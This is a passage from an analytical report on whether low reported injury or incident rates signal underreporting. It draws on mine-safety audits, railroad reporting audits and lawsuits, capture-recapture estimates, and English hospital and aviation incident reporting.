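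A second UIC summary, *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting*, puts the unmatched share at 71 percent instead of 66. Neither summary explains the difference. The 71 percent appears with the same capture rates as in the final report, 43 percent for acute cases and 6 percent for chronic ones, so it probably comes from that report, and the 66 percent from the journal article that followed. A change in the mix of cases could explain the difference. If the capture rates were the same in both versions, the unmatched share would be 71 percent if 38 percent of cases were chronic, and 66 percent if 24 percent were. The researchers may also have changed their matching rule.

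Part 50 was also poor at capturing cases that were severe or complex, that took a long time to resolve, or in which the worker had a lawyer. An operator who denies that the mine caused a miner's bad back has the same reason to leave it off Form 7000-1 as to contest the claim, even though a severe injury should be harder to hide. Some of these operators will have been acting in good faith, and the commission may have ruled against them years after the form was due.

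Heberger and Wurzelbacher cite an MSHA analysis estimating that 23 to 46 percent of mining injuries in Kentucky and California from 2000 to 2012 went unreported. Eastern Research Group matched compensation claims to company filings for the same two states, so the range may come from its work. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of Accuracy and Completeness of Nonfatal Injury and Illness Reporting* (2013) also estimated underreporting from what MSHA's inspectors and auditors had found on their own, and arrived at only 5 to 9 percent.

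| Evidence | Share unreported |
|---|---|
| MSHA's inspections and audits | 5–9% |
| Kentucky and California, 2000–2012 | 23–46% |
| Illinois, 2001–2013, all cases | 66% (71% in the other account) |
| Illinois, acute injuries | 57% |
| Illinois, chronic injuries and illnesses | 94% |

The audits and the linkage studies differ partly because they use different records. An auditor mainly sees the operator's files, which can be incomplete. Safety managers at the mines in the *Big Ridge* case testified that they had no way to make sure they knew of every injury, and reported to MSHA only what others at the mine told them. A claims database includes injuries the safety manager never heard about, as well as some that Part 50 does not cover. The audit figure is therefore probably too low. The linkage figures are probably too high as a measure of how often operators break the rule, although they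 omit injuries that miners neither reported to the company nor filed claims for.

### Estimating the injuries on neither list

Two-source estimation, also called capture-recapture, is a way to estimate how many injuries both lists missed. Ecologists use it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For injuries the formula is:

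estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose a mine reported 20 injuries to MSHA and its workers filed 15 compensation claims, with 5 injuries on both lists. MSHA's list contains 5 of the 15 claimed injuries, or a third. If it also contains a third of all the injuries, the mine had 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60 injuries. The two lists together contain 30 different injuries, so another 30 would be on neither.

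The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an injury's chance of being on the other. In mining, this assumption could fail in either direction. A miner who is afraid of losing his job may neither tell his employer nor file a claim, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If miners hire lawyers because companies refused to acknowledge their injuries, claims will be concentrated among unreported injuries, which makes the estimate too high.

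Matching errors also have a large effect. If the true overlap in the example were 10 and half of those matches were missed because of poor data, the correct total would be 30, not 60. Claims that were never reportable also inflate the estimate. If 5 of the 15 claims were for first aid and had no matching report, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to 40.

Kreshpaj and colleagues applied the method to Swedish injuries in 2013. Employers reported 70,063 to the national register, workers reported 44,075 directly to an insurance company, and 31,189 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, so about 16,000 injuries, or 16 percent, were on neither list. The paper gives 13,522, apparently because it applied its percentages to the 82,949 known injuries rather than the estimated total. The share on neither list was 18 percent for injuries that led to no specialist or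 hospital care and 3 percent for those that led to a hospital stay. This is why some analysts use deaths and severe injuries to check the count of minor ones.

The estimated share on neither list was also higher among workers with insecure jobs (23 percent) than among those with secure ones (15 percent). One would expect workers with insecure jobs to be afraid to report an injury at all, so the independence assumption is probably least accurate for them. If they tend to stay off both lists, the true gap between the two groups is wider than estimated.

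### Do mines with low rates report less completely?

The share of a mine's compensation claims that appear in its Part 50 filings estimates how completely it reports injuries. A researcher could sort mines by reported injury rate and check whether this share is lower among those with the lowest rates. The published summaries of the linkage studies group cases by type of injury, course of the claim and company size, but do not report this comparison.

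In Illinois, the smallest companies had the lowest capture rates. Cohen suggested that small mines may lack resources or established safety programs, which would mean they omit injuries more through poor administration than concealment. Mabila, Gracia and colleagues noted in *Injury and Illness Data for Illinois Mining Industry Employees, 1990 to 2012*, an earlier study of the state's compensation claims, that small establishments have a higher risk of injury. If small mines are more dangerous and also report less completely, the two effects can offset each other in the reported rate, and a regulator looking for low outliers would miss them.

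How strongly a low injury rate suggests underreporting depends on whether mines differ more in how dangerous they are or in how completely they report. Suppose the two are unrelated, and true rates typically vary by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and completeness by a factor of 1.25. Leaving chance aside, a mine that reports half its peers' rate would then be, on average, only about 6 percent below them in completeness. If completeness also varied by a factor of 2, the mine would be about 30 percent below. A linkage study with enough claims per mine could measure how much each varies.

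The closest thing to a test came from MSHA's own audits. In October 2010 the agency wrote to 39 mines asking for a year of records. MSHA's lawyer later said the mines would have met the screening criteria for "pattern of violations" status if their severity measures had not been so low. The status is for mines with a history of serious safety violations, and it lets MSHA order miners out of the mine more readily. MSHA suspected that the mines were underreporting injuries to avoid that status.

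ISHN's *MSHA audits uncover injury, illness underreporting at Kentucky mine* (2011) reported that 19 of the 39 mines had failed to report injuries or had understated the time that injured miners lost. The auditors found 76 such injuries, 47 of them at six mines that had belonged to Massey Energy. Two mines had still not handed over their records, so the share among the completed audits was probably 19 of 37, or 51 percent. This is close to the 55 percent in the first year of OSHA's recordkeeping program, but the MSHA result is more serious because OSHA's figure includes any recordkeeping violation.

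The audits do not show that low-rate mines report less completely than others, because MSHA did not publish a comparison with mines that had ordinary rates. MSHA also chose these mines partly because its own inspections had found bad safety records that did not fit their injury figures. A low rate is more suspicious when the regulator has independent evidence of danger, so the 51 percent figure may reflect that combination more than low rates in general.

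MSHA's theory about motive got less support. After the auditors corrected the figures, only four of the 19 mines met the criteria for a potential pattern of violations. The other 15 had underreported, but not by enough to explain why they were not on the list. The threat of pattern-of-violations status had also been fairly remote. At a U.S. Senate hearing about a year after 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, a speaker pointed out that no mine had received that status in the 32 years since Congress created it.

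### Access to records and the Inspector General's audit

The two mines that held back their records belonged to Peabody Energy. They gave MSHA their injury reports and headcounts but refused to hand over payroll and medical files, arguing that the agency could only demand records that regulations required them to keep. MSHA cited both mines and set a penalty of $4,000 a day for one of them. In April 2013 the Seventh Circuit ruled that Part 50 lets MSHA inspect any information it needs to verify the reports, including medical records, compensation filings and time sheets. The judges compared the demand to a subpoena and found it reasonable because it covered only one year and only records relevant to the two forms.

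The ruling binds only the states in that circuit, although the federal commission that hears mine safety cases had reached the same conclusion. MSHA still has no formal subpoena power (Rock Products, *Big Ridge's 10-Year Anniversary*, 2023), but the decision gave it access to far more than the "required records" it could demand before. Auditors who target mines with low reported rates need this access, because they cannot find missing forms by looking only at the ones the mine chose to file.

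A year later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Has Taken Steps to Detect and Deter Underreporting of Accidents* (2014) found that the agency relied on fines, closer scrutiny and publishing the names of violators. The Washington Examiner's *Underreporting of injuries in mines needs to be fixed* reported that MSHA had found more than 9,000 underreporting violations from 2000 to 2012, and Claims Journal's *Agency Says Mine Injuries Underreported* (2014) put the average penalty at $100. A fine that small would hardly deter a mine that wanted to keep its rate down from leaving out an injury.

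The auditors also found that some operators disciplined miners who repeatedly reported injuries, tested miners for drugs after an injury, or ran incentive programs that some miners saw as a reason not to report. MSHA had issued no guidance on these practices. In 2015 its head, Joseph Main, wrote to the industry to warn against programs that deter reporting (Rock Products 2015).

MSHA had only a rough estimate of how much mines underreported, and no information on which mines were most likely to do so. The year before, Eastern Research Group had proposed auditing some mines at random as well as those that looked suspicious, using the same rigorous procedure as in the 39 audits, and analyzing the random sample to improve the choice of targets. The random sample would supply the comparison group that the 39 audits lacked, and Eastern Research Group had worked out how large it should be.

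In its reply to the Inspector General, MSHA agreed that it needed better estimates and that only industry-wide audits could produce fairly reliable ones. It doubted it could spare the staff for those audits, but promised to consider sponsoring more studies.

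## Railroads: injury rates, lawsuits and reporting audits

MSHA doubted that it had enough staff to audit a whole industry. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, audits the accident and injury reporting of every large freight railroad every two years. It therefore doesn't need to use low injury rates to choose which of them to audit, and there is no sign that it has ever audited a railroad because its rate was low. Outside checks have still found injuries that the railroads didn't report and the audits missed.

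### What railroads report

FRA's rules, in Part 225 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require railroads to report every month on collisions at road crossings, accidents to trains and equipment, and deaths, injuries and occupational illnesses (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). Railroads must report all crossing collisions, but a derailment or other train accident only if the damage to track and equipment exceeds a dollar threshold, which FRA revises periodically. They must report a worker's injury if it requires medical care beyond diagnostic procedures such as X-rays, causes the worker to miss a day of work or leads to light duty, according to the news organization ProPublica.

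Railroads also supply the exposure figures. They submit monthly totals of train-miles, hours worked by employees, yard switching miles, passengers carried and passenger-miles in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Injury/Illness Summary*. A train-mile is one train of any length traveling one mile. Analysts usually divide worker injuries by hours worked, using the same 200,000-hour formula as BLS, and train accidents by train-miles.

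According to GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022), the largest railroads report their employees' service hours a second time, to the Surface Transportation Board, the industry's economic regulator. An auditor could compare the two filings to catch overstated hours, although the same company supplies both.

FRA's auditors have better access to files than MSHA's had before the *Big Ridge* ruling. Part 225 requires railroads to let them see relevant medical and claims records during business hours. A railroad can withhold a record as legally privileged without violating the rule, but FRA can subpoena the record, and the railroad can contest the subpoena.

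### GAO's visits to five railroads

For GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), auditors visited CSX, Union Pacific, Amtrak and two regional carriers, one of which had too few records to check. At the other four, they reviewed files on 521 injuries from 1987 that the companies knew about but had not reported. The railroads should have reported 61 of them, or 12 percent.

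The share of all reportable injuries that were missing was smaller. CSX's Baltimore and Atlanta divisions reported 550 injuries and wrongly left out 53, so their reporting was 91 percent complete (550 ÷ 603). This is an upper limit, because GAO, like MSHA's auditors, worked from the company's own files.

The railroads were worse at reporting severity. They reported 2,176 lost workdays for 156 injuries that had caused 8,023. At CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak, the reports GAO checked showed 51 injuries with at least 10 lost days, while company records showed 90. A severe-injury rate based on those reports would have been 43 percent too low, even if the railroads had reported every injury.

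Reporting of train accidents was even less complete at Union Pacific. Two of its divisions reported 51 accidents and left out 40 others that exceeded the damage threshold, or 44 percent of the total. The railroad had relied on damage estimates made at the scene, which were often too low, although repair shops usually had better estimates within a day or two.

GAO mostly blamed poor procedures. Safety offices reported to FRA without checking what the claims department knew about an injured worker's treatment and absence. The exception was the Chicago and North Western, a regional railroad whose safety and claims staff met every month to compare lists. GAO reviewed 24 injuries that the railroad had not reported and found that none were reportable. If the railroad had omitted injuries as often as CSX, there would have been only about a 4 percent chance of finding none in a sample that size.

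FRA projected from a sample that Conrail, a large freight railroad, should have reported 2,417 injuries instead of 1,644, which implies that it reported 68 percent of them. FRA partly blamed Conrail's failure to separate the officers responsible for reporting injuries from the operations officers who competed for safety awards. At Burlington Northern, where employee complaints had helped alert FRA, inspectors found 27 unreported injuries. The company then linked its safety and claims computers, and a follow-up review a year later found no further errors.

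GAO's tables also allow a small test of whether railroads with low rates had more missing reports. The rates below are each railroad's reported injuries and accidents for 1987 divided by its train-miles.

| Railroad | Reported injuries per million train-miles | Reportable injuries among unreported files | Reported accidents per million train-miles | Reportable accidents among unreported files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
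| Chicago and North Western | 36 | 0 of 24 | 10.8 | 0 of 20 |
| Union Pacific | 41 | 6 of 42 | 4.5 | 40 of 480 |
| CSX | 48 | 53 of 409 | 5.6 | 9 of 21 |

The Chicago and North Western had the lowest injury rate and the most complete injury reports, so an agency looking for underreported injuries would have picked the wrong railroad if it had audited the one with the lowest rate. For accidents, the railroad with the lowest rate, Union Pacific, did omit many. If Union Pacific left out 44 percent of its accidents across its whole system, its true rate was about 8.0, much closer to the Chicago and North Western's 10.8.

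Three railroads are too few to settle the question. GAO also checked only some divisions, the injury counts include passengers and members of the public, and a regional railroad may have more accidents per mile because it does more slow work in yards. But the table is consistent with GAO's warning that FRA might target the railroad that reported most accurately, because the agency could order a broad safety assessment of a railroad whose figures had worsened.

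GAO recommended that FRA make railroads adopt internal controls on reporting and let inspectors cite them for weak ones. Until then, inspectors could cite only individual errors, not the weak controls behind them. FRA's *Railroad Accident Reporting* (1996) introduced the requirement. The regulation now requires each railroad to have a written Internal Control Plan designed for "absolute accuracy". The plan must include a policy against harassing or intimidating anyone to discourage them from reporting an injury or getting proper treatment. Railroads with 15 or fewer employees covered by the federal limits on working hours need only the harassment policy, under amendments that the Federal Railroad Administration (1996) made the same year.

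Belt Railway's general counsel, who is also its director of human resources, maintains the company's *49 CFR 225 Internal Control Plan* (2025). A general counsel may be well placed to learn of injury claims, information that GAO found safety offices lacked, but also has reason to be careful about what the company admits.

### Lawsuits the injury database did not match

Railroad employees are outside the state workers' compensation systems that researchers used to check the mines. Under a 1908 federal law, they instead claim damages from their employer, in court if necessary. Researchers can therefore use court records as they used compensation claims in Illinois, though court records cover far fewer injuries.

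ProPublica reviewed more than 5,000 federal lawsuits from 2009 to 2022 against the country's six largest freight railroads. Its reporters selected complaints that described a worker's injury or death in enough detail, applied FRA's 300-page reporting guide to each and searched the agency's public database. When they found no match, they asked FRA to check its files. They found that at least 130 deaths and injuries were missing.

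Most of the missing cases were sprains, torn tendons and back injuries, which a company can more easily attribute to something off the job. Part 225 lets the railroad decide whether an injury is work-related. A CSX manager testified in 2018 that FRA's guide "gives us the right to make our best guess", and that FRA would then have to prove the company wrong. CSX also used this discretion to attribute two deaths to a "personal condition" and reported neither. An engineer had collapsed and died after walking for an hour over steep hills in 88-degree heat with two heavy bags, and a conductor had died of cardiac arrest after moving heavy equipment in freezing weather.

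The railroads denied failing to report injuries, saying that the cases did not meet FRA's criteria or that they did not believe the worker had been hurt on the job. Their trade association called the findings isolated incidents. Norfolk Southern did report one case after reviewing ProPublica's list.

FRA confirmed that the cases were absent from its records but declined to investigate any of them. Most were more than five years old, too old for it to penalize a violation. It declined to review 11 newer ones because it considers lawsuits an unreliable source. That objection is reasonable to a degree, since a complaint gives only the worker's side and the worker is asking for money. It is weaker for the cases in which FRA accepted ProPublica's account. Officials said that CSX should have reported both deaths, and that Norfolk Southern should have reported a contractor who lost three fingers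 in its rail yard.

The 130 cases cannot be used to estimate what share of injuries the railroads reported, because ProPublica did not publish how many of the lawsuits described an injury that the railroad *had* reported. They are also a small part of the injuries that go unreported. According to the FRA, one of its audits in 2023 found nearly 100 injuries that Union Pacific managers had hidden, almost as many as ProPublica found at six railroads over 14 years. Union Pacific said that its own audit had found and corrected the misclassified cases, and denied that its managers had an incentive to hide injuries.

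The rules allow railroads to leave some injuries out of their records. A Union Pacific freight car rolled over a Riceland Foods employee at Riceland's rail yard in Arkansas, and he lost both legs. Because he did not work for the railroad and was not on its land, Riceland reported the accident to OSHA, and it never entered Union Pacific's record.

### Audits on a fixed schedule

An FRA audit of a railroad's reporting takes about four months. Auditors look in company documents for injuries that the railroad judged unreportable, then review medical records and interview employees to check that judgment. This procedure suits the disputed cases that ProPublica found, but it is less likely to uncover an injury that left no accurate record. In one case from an earlier ProPublica investigation, a railroad official admitted paying a worker to hide a head injury. In another, according to a complaint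 to regulators, an official went into an emergency room with an injured worker and persuaded the doctor to change the discharge record.

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reviewed FRA's audits of railroads' reporting in May 2017. *FRA Has Taken Steps To Improve Safety Data Reporting* (Dubey) reprints the summary. FRA was auditing all the largest (Class I) railroads every two years, as required, but was not auditing all the smaller ones as often as it should. It had no standard audit procedure and did not train its auditors. Railroads' compliance had improved, but in 2015 inspectors still found more than 1,600 reporting defects and over 100 violations. The Inspector General attributed the defects partly to complicated rules and untrained reporting officers, much as GAO had blamed poor procedures in 1989. FRA agreed with five of the seven recommendations and partly with the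 other two. The House of Representatives passed a bill, the *FRA Safety Data Improvement Act*, requiring the agency to plan how to carry them out.

For the Class I railroads, the fixed schedule removes one reason to underreport. A railroad gets the same audit whether its injury rate is high or low, so it cannot avoid an audit by omitting cases, as a factory could under OSHA's records check in the 1980s. There were only seven Class I railroads in 2021, and six after a merger in 2023, so FRA can visit them all. But the railroads also know roughly when the auditors will come. Jared Cassity, a leader of the SMART union, told ProPublica that railroads get too much notice and deliberately leave some paperwork unfilled.

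The audits also carry little financial penalty. FRA usually just asks a railroad to correct its reports. ProPublica calculated that fines for all reporting failures at the Class I railroads totaled $30,011 in 2022, against combined revenue of $108 billion. The agency acknowledged that its penalties were too small to deter concealment and said only Congress could raise them.

A low injury rate would be more useful for choosing which smaller railroads to audit, because FRA does not always reach them on time. But many of the more than 600 freight railroads in the United States are so small that they could have a year without injuries by chance, as could the smallest nursing homes in OSHA's program.

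FRA could also check the reporting of deaths without relying on the railroads' judgment. Railroads must telephone a federal response center about every death on the job, whatever its cause. ProPublica could not determine what FRA does with these calls, which do not enter the official injury record. By comparing the calls with the written reports, FRA could find every death that a railroad phoned in but then decided not to report.

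### The 2026 rule changes

A 2025 FRA rule made only administrative updates to Part 225, such as new addresses. Two final rules with more substantive changes came out on August 31, 2026, and took effect 30 days later, but neither changes who decides whether an injury is work-related.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Retiring Form FRA F 6180.107 and Form FRA F 6180.150* (2026) cuts how long railroads must keep injury records from five years to three after the end of the year they cover. Three years is enough for an audit every two years, but a small railroad that FRA does not visit for five years could lawfully have discarded its oldest logs by the time the auditors arrive. FRA can still penalize violations up to five years old, so the log that would show an older one may no longer exist.

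The same rule eliminates a form for illnesses that a worker attributes to the job when the railroad lacks the information to decide whether the job caused them. The SMART union called the form a neutral record that auditors could check later. FRA replied that railroads rarely used it, because it required more than the ordinary form, and that it had little value in audits. On the evidence, the loss is small, because an optional form that railroads avoided would have captured few of the disputed cases that made up a large part of what ProPublica found missing.

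The Federal Railroad Administration's *Miscellaneous Amendments to FRA's Accident Reporting Regulations* (2026) gives railroads 15 calendar days, instead of seven working days, to log an injury after they learn of it. Unions warned that memories would fade and that companies would have longer to pressure injured workers. FRA answered that the period starts only when the railroad knows of the injury, and that the extra days would let the railroad obtain medical records. GAO's findings support the second point, since the Chicago and North Western reported accurately partly because it updated each case after 15 days. FRA added that it would not get information later because of the change, since it usually sees these logs only during an audit, months or years after the injury.

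### Train-miles, hours and ton-miles

GAO's 2022 report compared the seven Class I railroads from 2011 to 2021 by accidents and derailments per million train-miles and by injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. Over those years the railroads cut staff by about 28 percent and ran longer trains as part of a cost-cutting strategy called precision-scheduled railroading. FRA officials told GAO that the data were inconclusive about whether these changes had affected safety.

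When a railroad cuts its staff, injuries should fall even if safety stays the same, because fewer people are at work. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that deaths of railroad employees had fallen from 20 to 11 a year over a decade. With a workforce about 28 percent smaller, roughly 14 deaths would have been expected at an unchanged rate, so staff cuts could account for more than half of the fall. Dividing by hours worked corrects for this. Over the same decade, accidents per million train-miles rose.

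Longer trains can produce that rise without any additional accidents. Suppose a railroad has some accidents that depend on the number of trains, such as crew errors at signals, and others that depend on the number of cars, such as broken wheels. It then doubles the length of its trains and carries the same freight with half as many:

| | Short trains | Long trains |
|---|---|---|
| Train-miles | 20 million | 10 million |
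| Ton-miles | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Accidents that depend on trains | 20 | 10 |
| Accidents that depend on cars | 40 | 40 |
| Total accidents | 60 | 50 |
| Accidents per million train-miles | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Accidents per billion ton-miles | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The railroad has fewer accidents than before, but its accident rate per train-mile has risen by two-thirds. Its rate per ton-mile has fallen by a sixth. A ton-mile is one ton of freight carried one mile, so it measures the work done regardless of how many trains do it.

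The choice of denominator also affects how easily underreporting can be found. If the railroad with long trains reported only 30 of its 50 accidents, its rate would be 3.0 per million train-miles, the same as that of an honest railroad with short trains. Per billion ton-miles, its rate would stand out, at 0.30 compared with the honest railroad's 0.60.

Ton-miles are also a biased measure. Coal is heavier than consumer goods, so a railroad that mostly hauls coal accumulates more ton-miles with the same number of trains and cars, which lowers its accident rate per ton-mile. Some risks also have little to do with weight. A driver at a road crossing is exposed to each passing train, and a yard worker is exposed for each hour on shift. If long trains are harder to control, the rate per ton-mile may improve while the risk on each trip gets worse.

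A railroad's peers should therefore have similar traffic and trains of similar length, but such peers are hard to find in a group of six. It is more practical to match the denominator to the type of incident, using hours for injuries to workers, train-miles for crossing collisions, and ton-miles or car-miles for derailments caused by equipment and track. Railroads report hours and train-miles every month under Part 225, but not ton-miles, which FRA would have to take from the operating statistics that the large railroads file with the Surface Transportation Board.

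## Hospitals and airlines: when few reports count as a warning

GAO worried that FRA might single out a railroad whose figures had worsened only because it had started to report accurately. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, the yearly rise in recorded hospital incidents probably reflects better recording, and readers must not take it as a sign that care has become less safe. In the 2010s England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), went further and treated a low number of reports as a risk.

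### Reports per bed day

According to NHS England (2021), which took over the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), the National Patient Safety Agency set it up in 2003 as a voluntary scheme. Since 2010, hospitals have had to tell CQC about certain deaths and some other incidents, and NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) did so through the NRLS. Reporting other incidents remained voluntary. Staff could report any event that harmed a patient or could have done so, so the NRLS covered a much broader range of events than an OSHA log. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that about 70 percent of the 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals filed over the first decade involved no harm.

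The usual rate for English hospitals is reports per 1,000 bed days, where a bed day is one patient occupying a bed for one day:

reporting rate = (number of reports × 1,000) ÷ bed days

Dividing reports by admissions instead of bed days makes hospitals with short stays look like poor reporters. Suppose one hospital admits 50,000 patients for two days each and another admits 25,000 for four days each. Patients spend 100,000 days at risk in each hospital, so if both file 5,000 reports, both have a rate of 50 per 1,000 bed days. But the first hospital has a rate of 10 per 100 admissions and the second has a rate of 20.

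Official statistics compared each trust with others of the same type, such as general acute, specialist or mental health trusts, because the type of work affects the number and kind of reports. In Howell and colleagues' data, a report from a pharmacy had about three times the odds of involving no harm, and a report from obstetrics and gynecology had about 1.6 times the odds. Pharmacists check prescriptions and catch errors before the patient takes the drug, so a hospital with a busy pharmacy may file more reports without being more dangerous or more honest.

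### CQC's indicator of underreporting

A public inquiry into poor care at the Mid-Staffordshire trust concluded in 2013 that CQC had to monitor hospitals for risk, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. CQC responded with Intelligent Monitoring, a set of statistical indicators for every acute trust that helped it decide which to inspect first. Two of the indicators measured potential underreporting. One covered all patient safety incidents and the other covered only those that led to death or severe harm. CQC's *Intelligent Monitoring Report* (2014) on Sherwood Forest Hospitals gives these results:

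| Indicator | Observed | Expected | CQC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported incidents | 6,050 | 7,098 | No evidence of risk |
| Reported incidents with death or severe harm | 10 | 42.7 | No evidence of risk |
| Deaths of patients (hospital standardized mortality ratio) | 1,301 | 1,109 | Elevated risk |

The trust reported 10 deaths and severe injuries from safety incidents against an expected 42.7, and CQC did not flag it. If only chance made counts vary, 10 would be about five standard deviations below the expected number, so CQC's test must have allowed for large differences between ordinary trusts. That is reasonable, since staff judge for themselves how severe an incident was and whether it contributed to a death, but it meant that the test would flag only extreme cases.

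The last row makes the low count more suspicious because it shows that the trust had 17 percent more deaths than expected. MSHA had the same kind of independent evidence of danger when it chose its 39 mines. Most hospital deaths do not result from a safety incident, so both figures can be correct. CQC could still have asked the trust why they differed so much, but the scoring did not combine them. It gave one point for each "risk" and two for each "elevated risk". Sherwood Forest scored 7 out of a possible 186, and even the most serious flag for underreporting would have added only 2.

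CQC intended the indicators to raise questions for inspectors and did not base judgments on them alone. After the first 18 inspections under the new system, CQC's chief inspector of hospitals said that trusts in the highest-risk band had tended to deliver poorer care, with exceptions such as Nottingham. That finding concerns the overall score, to which the two underreporting indicators contributed little, so it is not evidence about those indicators.

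The regulator's interest in reporting put pressure on trusts. HSJ reported in *NPSA urges monthly patient safety reporting from trusts* that the National Patient Safety Agency had advised trusts to report more regularly to avoid scrutiny by CQC. NHS England published figures for each trust in *Monthly data on patient safety incident reports*, partly so that trusts themselves could watch for underreporting.

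CQC later replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a system called CQC Insight. The version for mental health trusts kept an underreporting indicator, which CQC (2022) defines as follows:

1. Count the incidents that the trust reported over 12 months, whatever the degree of harm.
2. Divide by the trust's total number of mental health patients over the most recent 12 months available, which may not be the same 12 months.
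3. Convert the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the trust and what CQC would expect from the other trusts, so that a lower ratio of reports to patients gives a higher score.
4. Rate the trust "worse" if the score is at least 2 and "much worse" if it is at least 3.

This method flags few trusts by design. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of trusts will score 2 or more, or about one in 50. About as many would be flagged if every trust doubled its reporting, because CQC set no fixed level of reporting as sufficient. In a paper on its statistical methods, CQC (2020) says it generally compares each trust with others, after allowing for size and in several cases for the mix of patients.

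The number of patients is also a doubtful denominator. A patient who sees a nurse at home once a month counts the same as one who spends the year on a ward, where staff are present to notice a fall or an assault. A trust that treats most of its patients at home will therefore tend to have a low ratio even if its staff report everything they see. Using bed days instead would fix this for the wards but leave out care in the community.

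CQC also became more cautious about what a low count meant. In an earlier edition of the same guidance, CQC (2020) wrote that reporting to the NRLS was mandatory and that underreporting might indicate a poor safety culture. Two years later, it no longer said that reporting was mandatory, and it gave "local technical problems with uploading incidents" as another possible cause of low counts. A separate indicator for irregular reporting rated a trust "worse" if it had sent data in only three or four of the past six months, and "much worse" if it had done so in two or fewer. A trust could avoid both ratings by uploading a single report every month.

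The mental health indicator was still in use in May 2022. Its data source, the NRLS, closed on June 30, 2024, when a new national system replaced it. CQC has since been working with NHS England to redevelop its patient safety indicators.

### Whether the rates track anything else

Howell and colleagues compared how many reports acute trusts made per 100 admissions in 2011 with other measures of quality. Reporting rates were fairly similar across trusts, with a median of 5.9 and an interquartile range of about 2. The rates had almost no correlation with a standardized measure of mortality (−0.01) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). With about 148 trusts, the true correlation with mortality is unlikely to be stronger than about 0.17 in either direction.

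This result is unsurprising, since a hospital can have a high reporting rate because it is dangerous or because its staff are open about incidents. If open hospitals are also safer, their openness raises the reporting rate while their safety lowers it, and the two effects may cancel out. Mortality is also a blunt measure of safety, and Howell and colleagues cite research showing that it is only weakly related to avoidable deaths.

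The evidence on lawsuits is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, hospitals that reported more incidents had significantly fewer claims against them. In the paper's tables, the correlation between claims per bed and the overall reporting rate is −0.15, which could easily be due to chance. The only significant relationship with claims is positive. Hospitals with more claims per bed reported more incidents that caused *harm*.

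The staff survey gives the best support for treating a low rate as a sign of underreporting. Reporting rates were higher at trusts where more staff said that the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and gave feedback on changes made after incidents (0.20), and lower where more staff said that it punished the people involved (−0.18). They were also higher where more staff said they had reported an incident in the past month (0.18), but not significantly higher where more staff said they had *seen* one (0.09). One would expect these results if the rate depended more on willingness to report than on the number of incidents. But the correlations are small, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in reporting rates between trusts. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess the safety of hospitals.

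Completeness has a lot of room to vary. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' case notes which found that the reporting system picked up only about 5 percent of errors that harmed patients. They also cite a US inspector general's finding that hospitals' systems captured 14 percent of the adverse events suffered by Medicare patients.

The pandemic allowed a more direct check, because NHS England collected covid infection figures separately. An analysis republished by the charity Patient Safety Learning compared these figures with the NRLS. Over 12 months, trusts reported almost 59,000 incidents of patients catching an infection in hospital to the NRLS. The separate data showed about 36,000 covid infections probably caught in hospital during the last seven of those months. Since the NRLS figure covered all infections and a longer period, it should have been higher at every trust.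 It was lower at about a third of trusts, which suggests that they left out at least some infections, whatever their overall reporting rate. Other trusts may have underreported too, because a trust's total could exceed its covid count and still omit many infections.

### What the new system did to comparisons

Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), the replacement for the NRLS, began taking reports in July 2021, and the last NHS trusts moved to it in July 2024. NHS England stopped publishing official statistics on incidents after October 2022 and resumed in April 2025.

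Figures from the two systems cannot be compared directly. NHS England calculated the average number of incidents per month in each system during the period when that system received most reports. Between the two periods, the average rose by 3 percent for incidents with no harm, 89 percent for those with moderate harm, and 128 percent for fatal ones. NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased this much. It suggests that staff may grade harm less accurately in an unfamiliar system, and that trusts no longer check the grades before sending them.

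Comparisons between trusts during the changeover are also unreliable. Most organizations kept sending reports to the old system after joining the new one, and NHS England does not know how many incidents appear in both. Adding the two counts could make a trust's reporting look better than it is, while using only one could make the trust look like an underreporter. To fill the gap in its statistics, NHS England published monthly counts for each trust, but it did not divide them by bed days or adjust them for mergers. It says it will consider adding rates.

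The new system also accepts reports from more kinds of organization, many of which file nothing. By December 2024, NHS England had received at least one incident report from 2,535 of England's 10,434 pharmacies (24 percent) and 982 of its 6,267 general practices (16 percent). A low rate would do little to identify underreporters among these providers until more of them file reports.

### Occurrence reports per flight

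Aviation has a similar reporting culture, and health care borrowed the idea of voluntary incident reporting partly from transport. European Union Regulation 376/2014, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report events that could pose a significant risk to safety. It also protects people who report from punishment by their employers, except in cases such as deliberate misconduct. If this protection works, an airline with many reports may have staff who trust the system.

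An aviation authority could look for airlines with few reports per flight, but the choice of denominator would affect which ones it found:

| | Short-haul airline | Long-haul airline |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Flight hours | 150,000 | 160,000 |
| Occurrence reports | 400 | 400 |
| Reports per 1,000 flights | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Reports per 1,000 flight hours | 2.7 | 2.5 |

In this invented example, the short-haul airline appears to file a fifth as many reports per flight as the other airline, but slightly more per hour. Flights are the better denominator for bird strikes and unstable landing approaches, which happen near the ground, while hours are better for turbulence and sick passengers. Comparing countries is harder still, because an airline licensed in one country may do most of its flying in others, so its reports would count toward one country's total and many of its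 flights toward another's.

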